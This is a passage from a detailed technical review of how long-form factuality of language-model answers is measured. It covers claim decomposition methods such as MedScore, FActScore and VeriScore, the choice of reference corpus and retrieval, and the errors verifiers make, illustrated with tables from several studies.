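Huang and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt on all 300 answers to find out what each part contributes. They then used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the resulting claims against its internal knowledge.

| Prompt | Claims per answer | Claims GPT-4o accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, no instructions | 18.2 | 44.1 |
| Instructions, no examples | 13.7 | 82.4 |
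| Instructions and four examples | 13.1 | 73.6 |
| Instructions and eight examples | 13.2 | 71.9 |
| Instructions and eight balanced examples | 12.3 | 75.4 |
| Instructions and ten balanced examples (final version) | 11.9 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instructions. With examples alone, the claims were about as poor as those from FActScore's prompt. Balancing the examples between sentences with claims and sentences without also seems to help. The unbalanced set of eight had three with claims for every one without.

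Instructions alone had a higher acceptance rate than the final version, but when Huang and colleagues read the resulting claims, they found the model often inferred plausible statements that weren't in the sentence. A decomposer can therefore raise a factuality score by adding true statements of its own. They sensibly chose the final version by reading the claims, but they don't report how many errors they found in each version.

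### Claim counts and the hand check

Huang and colleagues then compared MedScore with FActScore's prompt, also run on GPT-4o-mini, and with VeriScore's fine-tuned model. Two annotators checked every claim from ten randomly chosen answers. The lower part of the table gives the annotators' average counts. A claim can have more than one error.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
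| **All 300 answers** | | | |
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Zero-claim responses (%) | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |
| **Ten checked answers** | | | |
| Claims | 212 | 86 | 24 |
| Valid claims | 36 (17%) | 64 (74%) | 22 (92%) |
| Unverifiable | 79 | 8 | 1 |
| Hallucinated | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrongly structured | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Context-dependent | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| Redundant | 27 | 0 | 0 |

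VeriScore had the smallest share of invalid claims, but MedScore produced almost three times as many valid ones. FActScore's prompt produced more claims than the other two methods combined, but five in six of them were invalid. The choice of method strongly affects the final score. GPT-4o accepted only 32% of the claims from FActScore's prompt, although all three methods split the same answers.

MedScore is designed to preserve conditions, but its most common remaining error is the incomplete claim. About one claim in ten had lost a condition or modifier.

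Huang and colleagues also tried filtering MedScore's output with Core, which removes duplicates and claims that don't follow from the original sentence. On the ten checked answers, Core cut the list from 86 claims to 60, removing 22 of the 64 valid claims and only four invalid ones. MedScore's list had no redundant claims and only one hallucinated claim, so Core had little to remove. Core may also have rejected valid claims because MedScore deliberately rewords advice and commands.

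There are several reasons to treat the hand check with caution:

- Both annotators were authors of the paper. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they were applying definitions that MedScore's prompt was written to satisfy and FActScore's was not.
- Ten answers is a small sample, and these ten seem to have been shorter or simpler than usual. All three methods extracted fewer claims from them than their averages over the full set, by between a quarter and two fifths.
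- The prompt's first eight examples came from eight randomly sampled answers, and AskDocsAI served for both development and testing. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they kept those answers out of the hand check.

I still expect MedScore to beat FActScore's prompt on this kind of text, because the gap between 17% and 74% is too large for these problems to explain easily. The gap between MedScore and VeriScore is much less certain, since VeriScore's 92% is based on 24 claims.

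Omissions are the least well measured of the seven errors, because nobody listed the claims that the ten answers should have produced. The zero-claim rate catches only answers from which no claims were extracted, so a method that extracts one claim from an answer containing ten would pass. Physicians also did not label the claims true or false. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) later used MedScore to split 540 medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors.

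*VetScore* (2026) reports a larger manual check in veterinary medicine, covering 120 randomly selected text segments and the claims extracted from them. Eleven segments (9%) had problems: five slight changes of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved references and one uninformative claim. This rate is not directly comparable with MedScore's 26% of invalid claims, because the two reviews used different criteria and VetScore's counted segments rather than claims.

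### Tests on PUMA and CaLMQA

Huang and colleagues also tested MedScore on text they had not used to develop it. PUMA contains 10,067 answers to health questions on Yahoo! Answers, including the one about weight loss. Ordinary users wrote them, and they are short and full of slang. CaLMQA is a set of questions about culture, from which the researchers used 96 English ones that came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For CaLMQA, they changed only the prompt's opening sentence, removing its references to medicine. They also checked the claims against Wikipedia instead of medical texts and replaced the medical search model with a general one.

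| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA: claims per answer | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| PUMA: zero-claim responses (%) | 0 | 9.3 | 53.7 |
| CaLMQA: claims per answer | 22.6 | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| CaLMQA: zero-claim responses (%) | 0 | 0 | 7.3 |

The pattern matches the one on AskDocsAI. Neither set has the "I spoke to your doctor" phrasing, so that phrasing can't be the only reason the three methods differ so much. MedScore also correctly extracts no claims from some PUMA responses, because a few are as short as "powder."

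PUMA's creators had labelled parts of each answer as a cause, suggestion, piece of information, experience or question, which allowed a further test. Huang and colleagues counted the first three as checkable and asked GPT-4o-mini whether each claim followed from a checkable part. The rates were 60% for FActScore, 65% for MedScore and 82% for VeriScore. When they gave a score of −1 to every answer that had checkable content but yielded no claims, FActScore stayed at 60%, MedScore fell to 64% and VeriScore fell to 47%.

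MedScore's lead over VeriScore therefore depends on the size of a penalty that the researchers chose. Its lead over FActScore is only about four points. The test also doesn't measure whether claims are well formed. "The speaker has heard of using laxatives" passes because it follows from text labelled as checkable. The labels also have gaps. Two MedScore claims about bathing to bring down a fever failed because the original annotators had not labelled that advice as a suggestion.

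The weight-loss answer also suggests that the researchers sometimes judged their own method more leniently. They mark FActScore's "Using laxatives is mentioned as an option" as incomplete, but they accept MedScore's "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss". Both claims leave out that the writer recommended against laxatives. MedScore also changes "never healthy" to "generally considered unhealthy", which is easier to support.

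For CaLMQA, the paper gives claim counts and one encouraging example, but no manual check of the claims. The example is an answer about why US presidents must be born in the country. VeriScore extracts no claims from it, FActScore's prompt produces claims such as "It is tradition at this point", and MedScore names the requirement that "it" refers to.

### Keeping linked statements together

MedScore is designed to keep a condition attached to its claim, but it splits one sentence at a time. Some medical judgements depend on several statements together. A blood test result means little without its reference range, and a diagnosis may depend on a pattern of findings, none of which would be enough alone.

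Iqbal and colleagues argue that verifiers should check such statements together, as a group they call a *snippet*. They took 276 medical answers that an earlier project had split into 5,755 small claims, each labelled true or false by physicians. Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing grouped these claims into the 2,524 passages mentioned above. Six language models then judged both the claims and the passages without searching for evidence.

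The measure was F1 on false statements, which is high only if a model catches most of them and raises few false alarms. Grouping raised F1 for all six models. GPT-5.4, the strongest, went from 0.32 to 0.43. Among the passage types that needed grouping, chains of cause or condition gained the most, rising from 0.30 to 0.39.

Part of the gain came from clearer wording, because the annotators also rewrote each snippet to stand alone. When Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the small claims without grouping them, they recovered about a quarter of the gain on passages that needed grouping. MedScore already does this kind of rewriting, so the benefit of adding snippets to it would probably be somewhat smaller than the headline figures. Nobody has compared the two directly.

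Automatic grouping was less reliable than human grouping. When software first extracted small claims and then grouped them, four of the six models did worse than with the original small claims, though GPT-5.4 kept almost all of its gain. Some of the advantage of grouping also shrank or disappeared when the verifier was given the question and the full answer, especially with weaker models. This fits Dey and Collomosse's finding that giving the verifier the full claim recovers some of what splitting loses.

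Across all combinations, the choice of verifier changed the results about six times as much as the choice of model that made the snippets. A team with a weak verifier would probably gain more by replacing it than by refining how answers are split.

### Structured facts: imapScore

*imapScore*, a 2024 metric for medical question answering, replaces free-text claims with pairs of terms and values. GPT-4 extracts the pairs from the question, a human-written answer and the generated answer. GPT-4 then sorts them into what the question asks, the constraints that apply and the information in the reply. The score depends on how well the generated answer's pairs match those from the human answer, and a medical knowledge graph helps match different names for the same thing.

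Suppose an answer says that adults with a headache can take 400 mg of ibuprofen. The drug and the dose would be information, while the age group and the symptom would be constraints. Recording conditions separately, much as TriQua does with its qualifiers, makes them harder to lose. But this method requires a human-written answer to every question, whereas MedScore requires only a reference corpus and can therefore score answers to questions that no doctor has answered.

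### Questions from research papers: DAHL

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) kept free-text claims but used questions that avoid most of the difficulties of advice. Seo, Lim and colleagues used GPT-4 to write possible exam questions from 2,519 biomedical research papers, then removed those that only made sense to someone who had read the paper, such as questions about "the study". This left 8,573 questions in 29 categories. One asks how often a type of cyst called a cystic lymphangioma occurs in live births and where in the body it is most common.

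GPT-4o splits each response into claims, and a language model with web search labels each claim true, false or "unknown". The DAHL score is the average share of true claims per response. Any response with an "unknown" claim is excluded, which could bias the score because responses containing obscure or vague claims are more likely to be left out.

Responses to exam-style questions can be hard to split into claims. One model answered the cyst question by saying that "the authors" had reviewed 215,077 births at a single hospital, without saying who the authors were. The claims in that response would be context-dependent in MedScore's terms, and the study may not exist.

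To test the splitter, Seo and colleagues compared the number of claims that GPT-4o and a human annotator extracted from 99 responses and found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence, since two lists can have the same length but different contents. In a closer look at 33 responses, people split joined descriptions more often than GPT-4o did. They would divide "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" into two claims, while GPT-4o kept it as one.

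Scores from the complete DAHL pipeline had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with human scores on the 99 responses, which reflects errors in both splitting and checking. People also used neighbouring claims to work out what a pronoun meant, whereas the automatic checker received each claim alone and tended to return "false" or "unknown".

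## Choosing the reference corpus

The same list of claims can get very different scores when checked against different sources. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods in October 2026 and found that the choice of source affected the scores more than the choice of method.

### Wikipedia and the wider web

In the 2023 check of claims about little-known people, 3 of the 30 that Wikipedia did not support had support elsewhere on the web. Because there were only 30 such claims, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%.

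Even at the top of that range, ChatGPT would be much less accurate on obscure people than on famous ones. If 27% of the claims judged unsupported for the most obscure group were true, its score for that group would rise from 16% to about 39%, still half its score for the best-known group.

Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect in their 2026 comparison. They used the same verifier to check each biography claim against ten web search results and against the subject's own article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. With Wikipedia instead of web results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and its average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Precision also fell by about twenty points for every training method that produced long responses. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while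 nearly all the claims with Wikipedia support also had web support.

The ranking also changed. On web evidence, two training methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the untrained model (0.338 and 0.342). On Wikipedia evidence, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A researcher who used only Wikipedia could therefore have reported that FactGRPO makes a model more accurate, which the web results don't support.

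These figures imply that about 30% of the claims rejected on Wikipedia evidence had support on the web, compared with 10% in the 2023 sample. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study searched Wikipedia. The 2023 fact-checkers could read whole pages and move on to others. The 2026 verifier received 25-word extracts from a single article, so it may have missed evidence elsewhere in that article.

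The verifier's acceptances were also less reliable when they were based on Wikipedia. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, using the same evidence as the verifier. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the acceptances based on web evidence but only 76% of those based on Wikipedia. A stricter test therefore doesn't fully explain the lower Wikipedia scores.

The biographies that Min and colleagues tested also favoured Wikipedia, because they sampled only people who had an article. *LLMPEDIA* let language models choose their own subjects, and Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of them. For GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the articles that did exist supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and could not settle the other 30.5%. Almost all of the lost score therefore came from missing evidence rather than contradictions.

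For subjects without a Wikipedia article, the project searched 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. Those sites supported 57.6% of the claims for which the search found usable evidence. This doesn't show that they are a worse source than Wikipedia, because the Wikipedia figure covers different subjects, and the ones missing from Wikipedia are probably harder to write about.

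OpenAI used the open web as the reference corpus for the biography test in its GPT-5 system card. This avoids penalising a model for facts that Wikipedia omits, but it lets in pages of uneven quality. Search results also change over time, so another team can't repeat the test on exactly the same evidence.

A saved collection of pages makes checks repeatable, but it goes out of date. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, released one for a benchmark covering 10,000 subjects. It contains each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, collected in March 2026.

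### Adding more pages

It is hard to say when a corpus is large enough. Giordano and Razniewski used a language model to compare collections of different sizes for 100 of their subjects. Twenty documents contained 55% of the information in fifty and 41% of that in two hundred. A true but minor detail could easily be missing from a smaller collection.

Adding pages to the reference corpus can lower a score in practice, even when the new pages don't contradict the existing ones. In principle, such pages can only raise the score, because every claim that had support still has it. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had language models write texts about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They checked the claims against the subject's own Wikipedia page, then added the top ten results from Wikipedia's search. For little-known subjects, they also tried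 adding the pages that link to the subject's page.

The table gives the share of supported claims in English responses by GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

| Subjects | Llama: own page | Llama: with search results | Llama: with linking pages | GPT-5: own page | GPT-5: with search results | GPT-5: with linking pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known rivers | 0.58 | 0.55 | – | 0.74 | 0.66 | – |
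| Well-known disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | – | 0.88 | 0.76 | – |
| Well-known cars | 0.53 | 0.52 | – | 0.77 | 0.67 | – |
| Little-known rivers | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Little-known disasters | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Little-known cars | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Checking claims against extra pages raised Llama's scores on little-known subjects, whose own pages tend to be short. It lowered both models' scores on well-known subjects, and GPT-5's fell much more than Llama's. On well-known disasters, GPT-5's lead over Llama shrank from 16 points to 6, although the texts being scored were the same.

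The likely reason is that the verifier received only the five top-ranked paragraphs for each claim, so a paragraph from another page could displace a more useful one from the subject's own page. Braslavski and colleagues suggest that the main pages of well-known subjects already contained enough information, so the additions contributed little.

Extra pages can lead the verifier to accept claims it would otherwise reject. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall and localized flooding. The verifier rejected both claims when it had only the storm's own page and accepted them once it had the search results. GPT-5 also wrote that Edouard never reached hurricane strength, which the verifier accepted only when it had the linking pages.

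A wider search also brings in other subjects with the same name. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and in the collection from which the researchers drew their sample, more than 3,000 names belong to more than one river. A page that matches the name may therefore describe a different river, unless it links to the right article.

The problem was worse in Chinese, where adding search results cut GPT-5's overall score from 0.38 to 0.20 on rivers and from 0.40 to 0.18 on disasters. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the search ranked Chinese passages poorly and gave the verifier misleading ones.

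### How well supported Wikipedia is

A verifier that accepts a claim because it appears in Wikipedia relies on Wikipedia's own sources. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined those sources for 1,485 articles about people, including everyone in the FActScore study. They split the articles into claims and had GPT-4o-mini judge the support for each one.

Wikipedia's guidelines say that an article's introduction should not contain significant information missing from the rest of the article. The model found no support in the rest of the article for 19.3% of the claims in introductions. Many of these were dates and places of birth or death. The model checked claims in the main text against freely available online sources cited in the same sentence. Those sources did not support 26.5% of the claims.

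This result means that readers often can't trace a "supported" claim any further than Wikipedia itself, but it doesn't show that a quarter of Wikipedia is wrong. Many Wikipedia articles rely on books and paywalled articles, which Walden and colleagues did not check, and editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain, since human annotators agreed only moderately when they tried the same task on 160 claims.

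Wikipedia's mistakes can also appear in the text being scored. PerplexityAI wrote that Sajid Nadiadwala had won several awards for a first-time director for his film *Kick*. A Wikipedia sentence contained the same claim and cited a news article that did not support it, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed only one award. The human fact-checker rejected the claim. An automatic verifier given only the incorrect sentence would probably have accepted it.

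Even closely related sources can conflict on simple facts. In September 2025, Wikipedia gave the length of the Chicago River as 156 miles, while Wikidata wrongly gave it as 1.6 miles. The correct figure in a response would pass a check against Wikipedia but fail one against Wikidata.

### Checking medical answers

In three of their tests on the 300 AskDocsAI answers, Huang and colleagues gave each claim to a language model without any documents, so the model had to judge it from its training. One of these models, OpenBioLLM, is a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine.

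Another test used MedCorp, which combines PubMed's biomedical papers with textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of review articles for clinicians. The verifier, Mistral Small 3, received ten MedCorp passages for each claim. It also compared the claims with the doctor's original reply on Reddit. The table shows the average percentage of claims accepted for three ways of splitting the same answers into claims.

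| Checked against | FActScore's claims | MedScore's claims | VeriScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32.0 | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| Mistral Small 3's own knowledge | 46.1 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | 84.3 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| MedCorp | 50.0 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
| The doctor's original reply | 80.9 | 94.7 | 94.4 |

With MedScore's claims, the result ranges from 70% to 96%. The source also affects which system's claims score higher. VeriScore's score five points higher when GPT-4o relies on its own knowledge, while MedScore's score two points higher when the verifier uses MedCorp. VeriScore's figures cover only the 256 answers from which it extracted at least one claim.

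OpenBioLLM's scores are probably high because it accepts almost any claim. Each model had instructions to answer "False" if it could not verify a claim, but OpenBioLLM still accepted 84% of the claims from FActScore's prompt. The hand check of ten answers had found only 17% of such claims valid. Huang and colleagues also found that OpenBioLLM was poor at separating valid from invalid claims. GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 were better at rejecting claims that nobody could verify, such as "Your doctor wanted to clarify a few things".

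When a model's own knowledge is the reference, the reader also has no passage to inspect, and that model may have learned the same misconceptions as the one that wrote the answer.

Scores for MedScore's and VeriScore's claims differ by about 26 points between OpenBioLLM and MedCorp, but this gap exaggerates the effect of using documents because the verifier changes too. Mistral Small 3 checked claims both with and without documents, so its results make a fairer comparison. Giving it MedCorp passages lowered the score for MedScore's claims from 78.1% to 70.1%, and from 71.3% to 61.6% on PUMA, the collection of health answers by ordinary users.

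Documents can also raise the score. On the non-medical CaLMQA questions, giving Wikipedia passages to Mistral Small 3 raised the score from 62.6% to 69.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the wrongly rejected medical claims to missing evidence, which either wasn't in MedCorp or didn't turn up in the search.

### Why the doctor's reply is not a test of truth

The AskDocsAI answers are rewordings of the doctors' replies, so their 94.7% score against those replies measures how faithful the rewording was. It does not show that physicians endorsed the answers. A claim that repeated a doctor's mistake would pass, and a correct warning that the model added would fail.

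The comparison also counts statements that have nothing to do with medicine as supported. Huang and colleagues found that many claims about the conversation with the doctor passed because the reply contained or implied them. They therefore use the score only to show that the rewritten answers stayed close to the originals. A patient's record is a more suitable reference for summarising that record, but an answer to a stranger's question on Reddit makes general medical claims that one doctor's comment isn't enough to verify.

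### PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks

MedCorp originally included Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues removed it after finding plots of medical television shows and films in some of the retrieved passages they read. This seems a sensible precaution, since a verifier might treat a fictional treatment as evidence for a real one. They don't say how often such plots were retrieved, so it isn't clear how much removing Wikipedia changed the scores.

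They also tested the remaining collections separately, using MedScore's claims. In this test the verifier received five passages per claim instead of ten, so the scores can be compared with one another but not with the 70.1% above.

| Corpus | Passages available | Claims accepted (%) | Time to check all claims (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 66.6 | 59 |
| StatPearls | 301,200 | 69.3 | 23 |
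| Textbooks | 125,800 | 68.9 | 26 |
| StatPearls and textbooks | 427,000 | 70.0 | 25 |
| All three | 24.3 million | 66.9 | 54 |

Leaving out PubMed removes 98% of the passages, yet it raises the score by three points and cuts the time by more than half. When all three collections were available, 91.4% of the retrieved passages came from PubMed, which explains why the combined score is so close to the score for PubMed alone.

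The smaller collections may do better because textbooks and review articles often state general advice, much as MedScore's claims do. A PubMed paper is more likely to report what happened to a particular group of patients. That may be why the verifier found no support for the claim about time off work after wrist surgery.

But the same generality can also help a false claim pass. Huang and colleagues found that claims that had lost their conditions often matched many documents and were accepted, even though they were wrong for the case in question. Three extra points could come from true claims that are now supported, false claims that are wrongly accepted, or both.

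A higher score doesn't show that a corpus is better. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true. One corpus supports 70 of the true claims and none of the false ones, for a score of 70%. Another supports 65 of the true claims and 15 of the 20 false ones, for a score of 80%. The second score matches the real accuracy, but using that corpus means accepting most of the false claims.

Telling these situations apart requires claims that physicians have already labelled true or false, which AskDocsAI doesn't have. Huang and colleagues kept all three collections to have as much relevant and reliable material as possible. That is a reasonable argument for breadth, but neither it nor the scores show which collection gives the most accurate verdicts.

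### Conflicting and outdated evidence

Min and colleagues suggested that FActScore could use scientific papers to check scientific claims. But the method assumes that the corpus doesn't contradict itself, and a corpus of medical research probably would, because studies disagree and old papers stay in it after doctors have changed their practice.

For example, one PUMA answer recommends treating a fever by bathing in lukewarm water with rubbing alcohol added. Doctors once used alcohol to cool feverish patients, but they now warn against it because the body can absorb dangerous amounts through the skin and lungs. A large medical corpus could contain both the old advice and the warning.

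MedScore has no rule for preferring the warning. Its search ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the claim, regardless of their date or the strength of the study. The verifier must then answer "True" or "False" based on the passages, without instructions on what to do if they disagree. The verdict may therefore depend on which passages rank highest.

MedScore's decomposition adds to the problem in this case because one of the claims it extracted, "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water", doesn't mention fever. That claim is true and harmless as written, so even an up-to-date corpus might not expose the dangerous advice behind it.

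Other evaluators do have a rule for conflicting sources. Braslavski and colleagues ask whether at least one paragraph supports the claim. Under that rule, a single old paper recommending alcohol baths would be enough to count the recommendation as supported, even if many newer papers warned against them.

Giordano and Razniewski instruct their verifier to answer "neutral" if the passages both support and contradict a claim. That rule would deny credit to the alcohol advice, but also to the correct warning if the old paper were among the passages. Their benchmark covers general knowledge, where such conflicts are probably less common than in medicine. Reporting conflicts as a separate category would at least let a clinician review the disputed claims.

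Preferring the newest source isn't a safe general rule, although it would handle the alcohol example. A small new study shouldn't outweigh a guideline based on dozens of earlier trials. A medical evaluator would need to consider the type, quality and date of the evidence, and to know whether a newer guideline had replaced an older one.

An outdated corpus can also make a correct answer look wrong. If a model gives a recommendation that doctors adopted last month, a corpus saved last year may contain only the older advice. The verifier would then reject the better answer and accept the outdated one. Updating the corpus fixes this, but scores from before and after the update are then not directly comparable unless the evaluator rechecks the old answers.

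## Finding the evidence: what retrieval misses

A verifier checks each claim against only the few passages that a search program retrieves from the reference corpus. It can therefore label a true claim "not supported" when the search misses evidence that the corpus contains.

### How the search picks passages

Before checking starts, software cuts every document in the corpus into passages, often a few sentences long. For each claim, the search program scores the passages for relevance and gives the verifier only the $k$ highest-scoring ones.

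One common scoring method, BM25, looks for words that the claim and the passage share. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the formula adjusts for the length of the passage. Another method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then compares the claim's list $q$ with each passage's list $p$ by cosine similarity:

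$$\text{similarity}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

If a text claims that Edda Lindqvist, the invented botanist, taught at the University of Bergen, and her encyclopedia entry says she "lectured" there, BM25 can match her name and "Bergen" but not "taught". An embedding model would probably place "taught" close to "lectured", but BM25 tends to be better at matching exact names and numbers.

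Some systems combine the two, including the one that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. In that system, a passage's score is the sum of $1/(60+r)$ over both rankings, where $r$ is its position counted from zero. A passage that comes third in both rankings scores 2/62, or 0.0323, slightly more than one that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other, which scores 1/60 + 1/69, or 0.0312. Another model then reads the claim alongside each of the top 40 passages and reorders them, and at most eight go to the verifier.

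### Why FActScore's search was easy

FActScore's automatic version searches only the subject's Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues cut the page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the verifier five of them.

In the FActScore paper's tests, the search method made almost no difference. The verifier's F1, an accuracy measure, was 78.5 with BM25 and 78.9 with an embedding model on InstructGPT's biographies, 70.8 and 71.4 on ChatGPT's, and 69.1 and 69.2 on PerplexityAI's. This isn't surprising, because the verifier gets five passages, which can hold about 950 words, so it sees all of any shorter page whichever method ranks the passages.

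The retrieval method matters more when the search covers all of Wikipedia. Pavlíček and colleagues used claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, and FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to be difficult for automatic checkers. For 128 of the claims, annotators had marked the sentences that settle whether the claim is true. The search had to find those sentences among 20.8 million passages. BM25 found a complete set of evidence for 86 claims, an embedding model for 111 and the combined method for 109.

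Better retrieval did not clearly lead to better verdicts, though. BM25 gave slightly higher accuracy than the combined method on FEVER and slightly lower accuracy on FEVER 2.0, possibly because the verifier could sometimes reach the right answer from passages the annotators hadn't marked.

Medical questions usually have no dedicated page, so evidence on how long to stay off work after wrist surgery could be in a textbook, a review article or any of thousands of papers. MedScore therefore uses an embedding model designed for biomedical text to rank about 24 million passages for each claim.

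### What went wrong in 30 verdicts

Min and colleagues examined 30 of FActScore's wrong verdicts, all made by ChatGPT, their most accurate verifier on individual claims. Most of the errors involved the evidence, even though the search was easy.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share (%) | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No direct evidence in the five passages | 70 | 21 |
| Distraction by other passages | 17 | 5 |
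| Claim unclear without its context | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict despite the right passage | 3 | 1 |
| Mistake in the human label | 3 | 1 |

With only 30 cases, the true share of errors caused by missing evidence could plausibly be between about 52% and 83%. But only one verdict was a plain misreading of the right passage, so improving only the verifier's reading would probably not have fixed most of these errors.

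In the five distraction cases, ChatGPT gave the right answer when it received only the correct passage. This makes $k$ hard to choose, because a larger $k$ is more likely to include the evidence but also adds passages that can mislead the verifier.

Pavlíček and colleagues traced a larger set of errors through each stage of the search. They added 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with archived web pages to search. Across all three collections, their combined search led to 90 errors on claims with known evidence:

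- In 37 cases, at least one page that the annotators had cited was missing from the archive.
- In 28 cases, the evidence was in the corpus but the search didn't find all of it.
- In three cases, the search found the evidence but dropped part of it when choosing the final passages.
- In 20 cases, the verdict was wrong although the search had delivered everything it was looking for.
- The other two were technical failures.

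A better search could not have recovered the 37 missing sources, but other pages might have settled some of those claims. The 20 cases may also include some retrieval failures. For AVeriTeC, the researchers counted a page as found if the verifier received any passage from it, even if that passage lacked the relevant text.

### More passages for medical claims

Huang and colleagues tested how many passages MedScore needs by checking the same AskDocsAI claims with five different values of $k$.

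| Passages per claim | Claims accepted (%) | Time to check all claims (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.9 | 54 |
| 10 | 70.1 | 76 |
| 15 | 71.3 | 86 |
| 20 | 72.2 | 108 |
| 25 | 72.8 | 144 |

Going from five passages to ten added 3.2 points and 22 minutes, while going from 20 to 25 added only 0.6 points and another 36 minutes. Huang and colleagues chose ten as a compromise. The times come from a single run, so small differences between them may not mean much.

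More than 70% of the rejections at five passages were attributed to a lack of direct evidence. Since the verifier rejected about 33% of the claims, missing evidence accounts for the rejection of at least 23% of all claims. Using 25 passages instead of five raised the score by only six points. Much of the missing evidence was therefore either ranked below the top 25 passages or not in the corpus, and some of the claims were presumably false. The six-point gain may also include false claims that the verifier accepted because of a loosely related passage.

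Web search results also become less useful further down the list, but only gradually. Song and colleagues had annotators mark whether each of the top ten Google results supported or contradicted a claim. The first result did so 35.6% of the time, and each of the next four did so more than 30% of the time. The rate was 27 to 29% for results six to nine and 13.3% for the tenth. Stopping at five results would have discarded a lot of useful evidence.

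### How PubMed crowds out the textbooks

In the earlier comparison of medical collections, MedScore's score fell from 70.0% to 66.9% when PubMed was added to StatPearls and textbooks. The corpus still contained all the earlier evidence, but most of the StatPearls and textbook passages no longer reached the verifier.

Huang and colleagues counted where the 17,920 retrieved passages came from when all three collections were available.

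| Collection | Share of the corpus (%) | Passages retrieved | Share of retrieved passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 98.2 | 16,375 | 91.4 |
| StatPearls | 1.2 | 1,297 | 7.2 |
| Textbooks | 0.5 | 248 | 1.4 |

On average, the verifier received one StatPearls passage for every three claims and one textbook passage for every 14 claims. Without PubMed, all five passages for each claim came from those two collections.

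PubMed supplied most of the retrieved passages because it is so large that it has several close matches for almost any claim, not because the search was biased towards it. StatPearls supplied about six times as many passages as its share of the corpus would predict, and textbooks almost three times as many. A close match may still not contain the evidence needed to check the claim. For example, a paper on wrist surgery can share most of a claim's vocabulary without mentioning when patients can go back to work.

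The same kind of displacement probably explains why Braslavski and colleagues saw scores fall when they added Wikipedia pages to the search for well-known subjects.

Raising $k$ can make up for the lower score, but it slows the check. Ten passages from all three medical collections gave 70.1%, almost the same as five from StatPearls and textbooks, but took 76 minutes instead of 25. A faster solution, which Huang and colleagues did not test, might be to reserve some of the places for each collection so that the verifier always gets at least one textbook passage.

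### Claims that no single passage can settle

Some claims are hard to check even when the search ranks individual passages well. PerplexityAI wrote that the notable films of the actress Julia Faye included *Cleopatra* (1934). The human fact-checker rejected this because Faye's Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, nor does the film's page mention her. No sentence states that she wasn't in it, so a verifier with five passages about her career can't determine whether the film is missing from her whole page or only from those passages.

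Other claims can be checked only by combining several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is spread over three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim's wording could easily miss it.

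Broad judgements are even harder to check. Song and colleagues examined the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing world. A search result is unlikely to prove this in a sentence or two, and a careful answer would have to draw on many documents.

Over-general claims, by contrast, match too many passages. In MedScore, the claim also serves as the search query. If the decomposer drops a patient's kidney disease from a claim about a drug, the search returns passages about patients in general, and the verifier receives neither the condition nor any passage about the danger it creates. Retrieving more passages won't help much, since they will probably be about the same general population.

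### Searching more than once

SAFE, a method introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, has a language model send repeated queries to Google for each claim, much as a person who finds nothing useful will usually try different search terms.

*FactBench* (2024) prompts a language model to search repeatedly. In each round, the model receives its previous queries and their results. It must then write a new query for information it hasn't yet found, and explain in two or three sentences why the query should help.

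Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with the human labels from the 2023 FActScore study. That comparison covers only biographies, although they also used SAFE on answers about 38 topics, including medicine. Good agreement on biographies is weak evidence of how well SAFE would check advice to patients.

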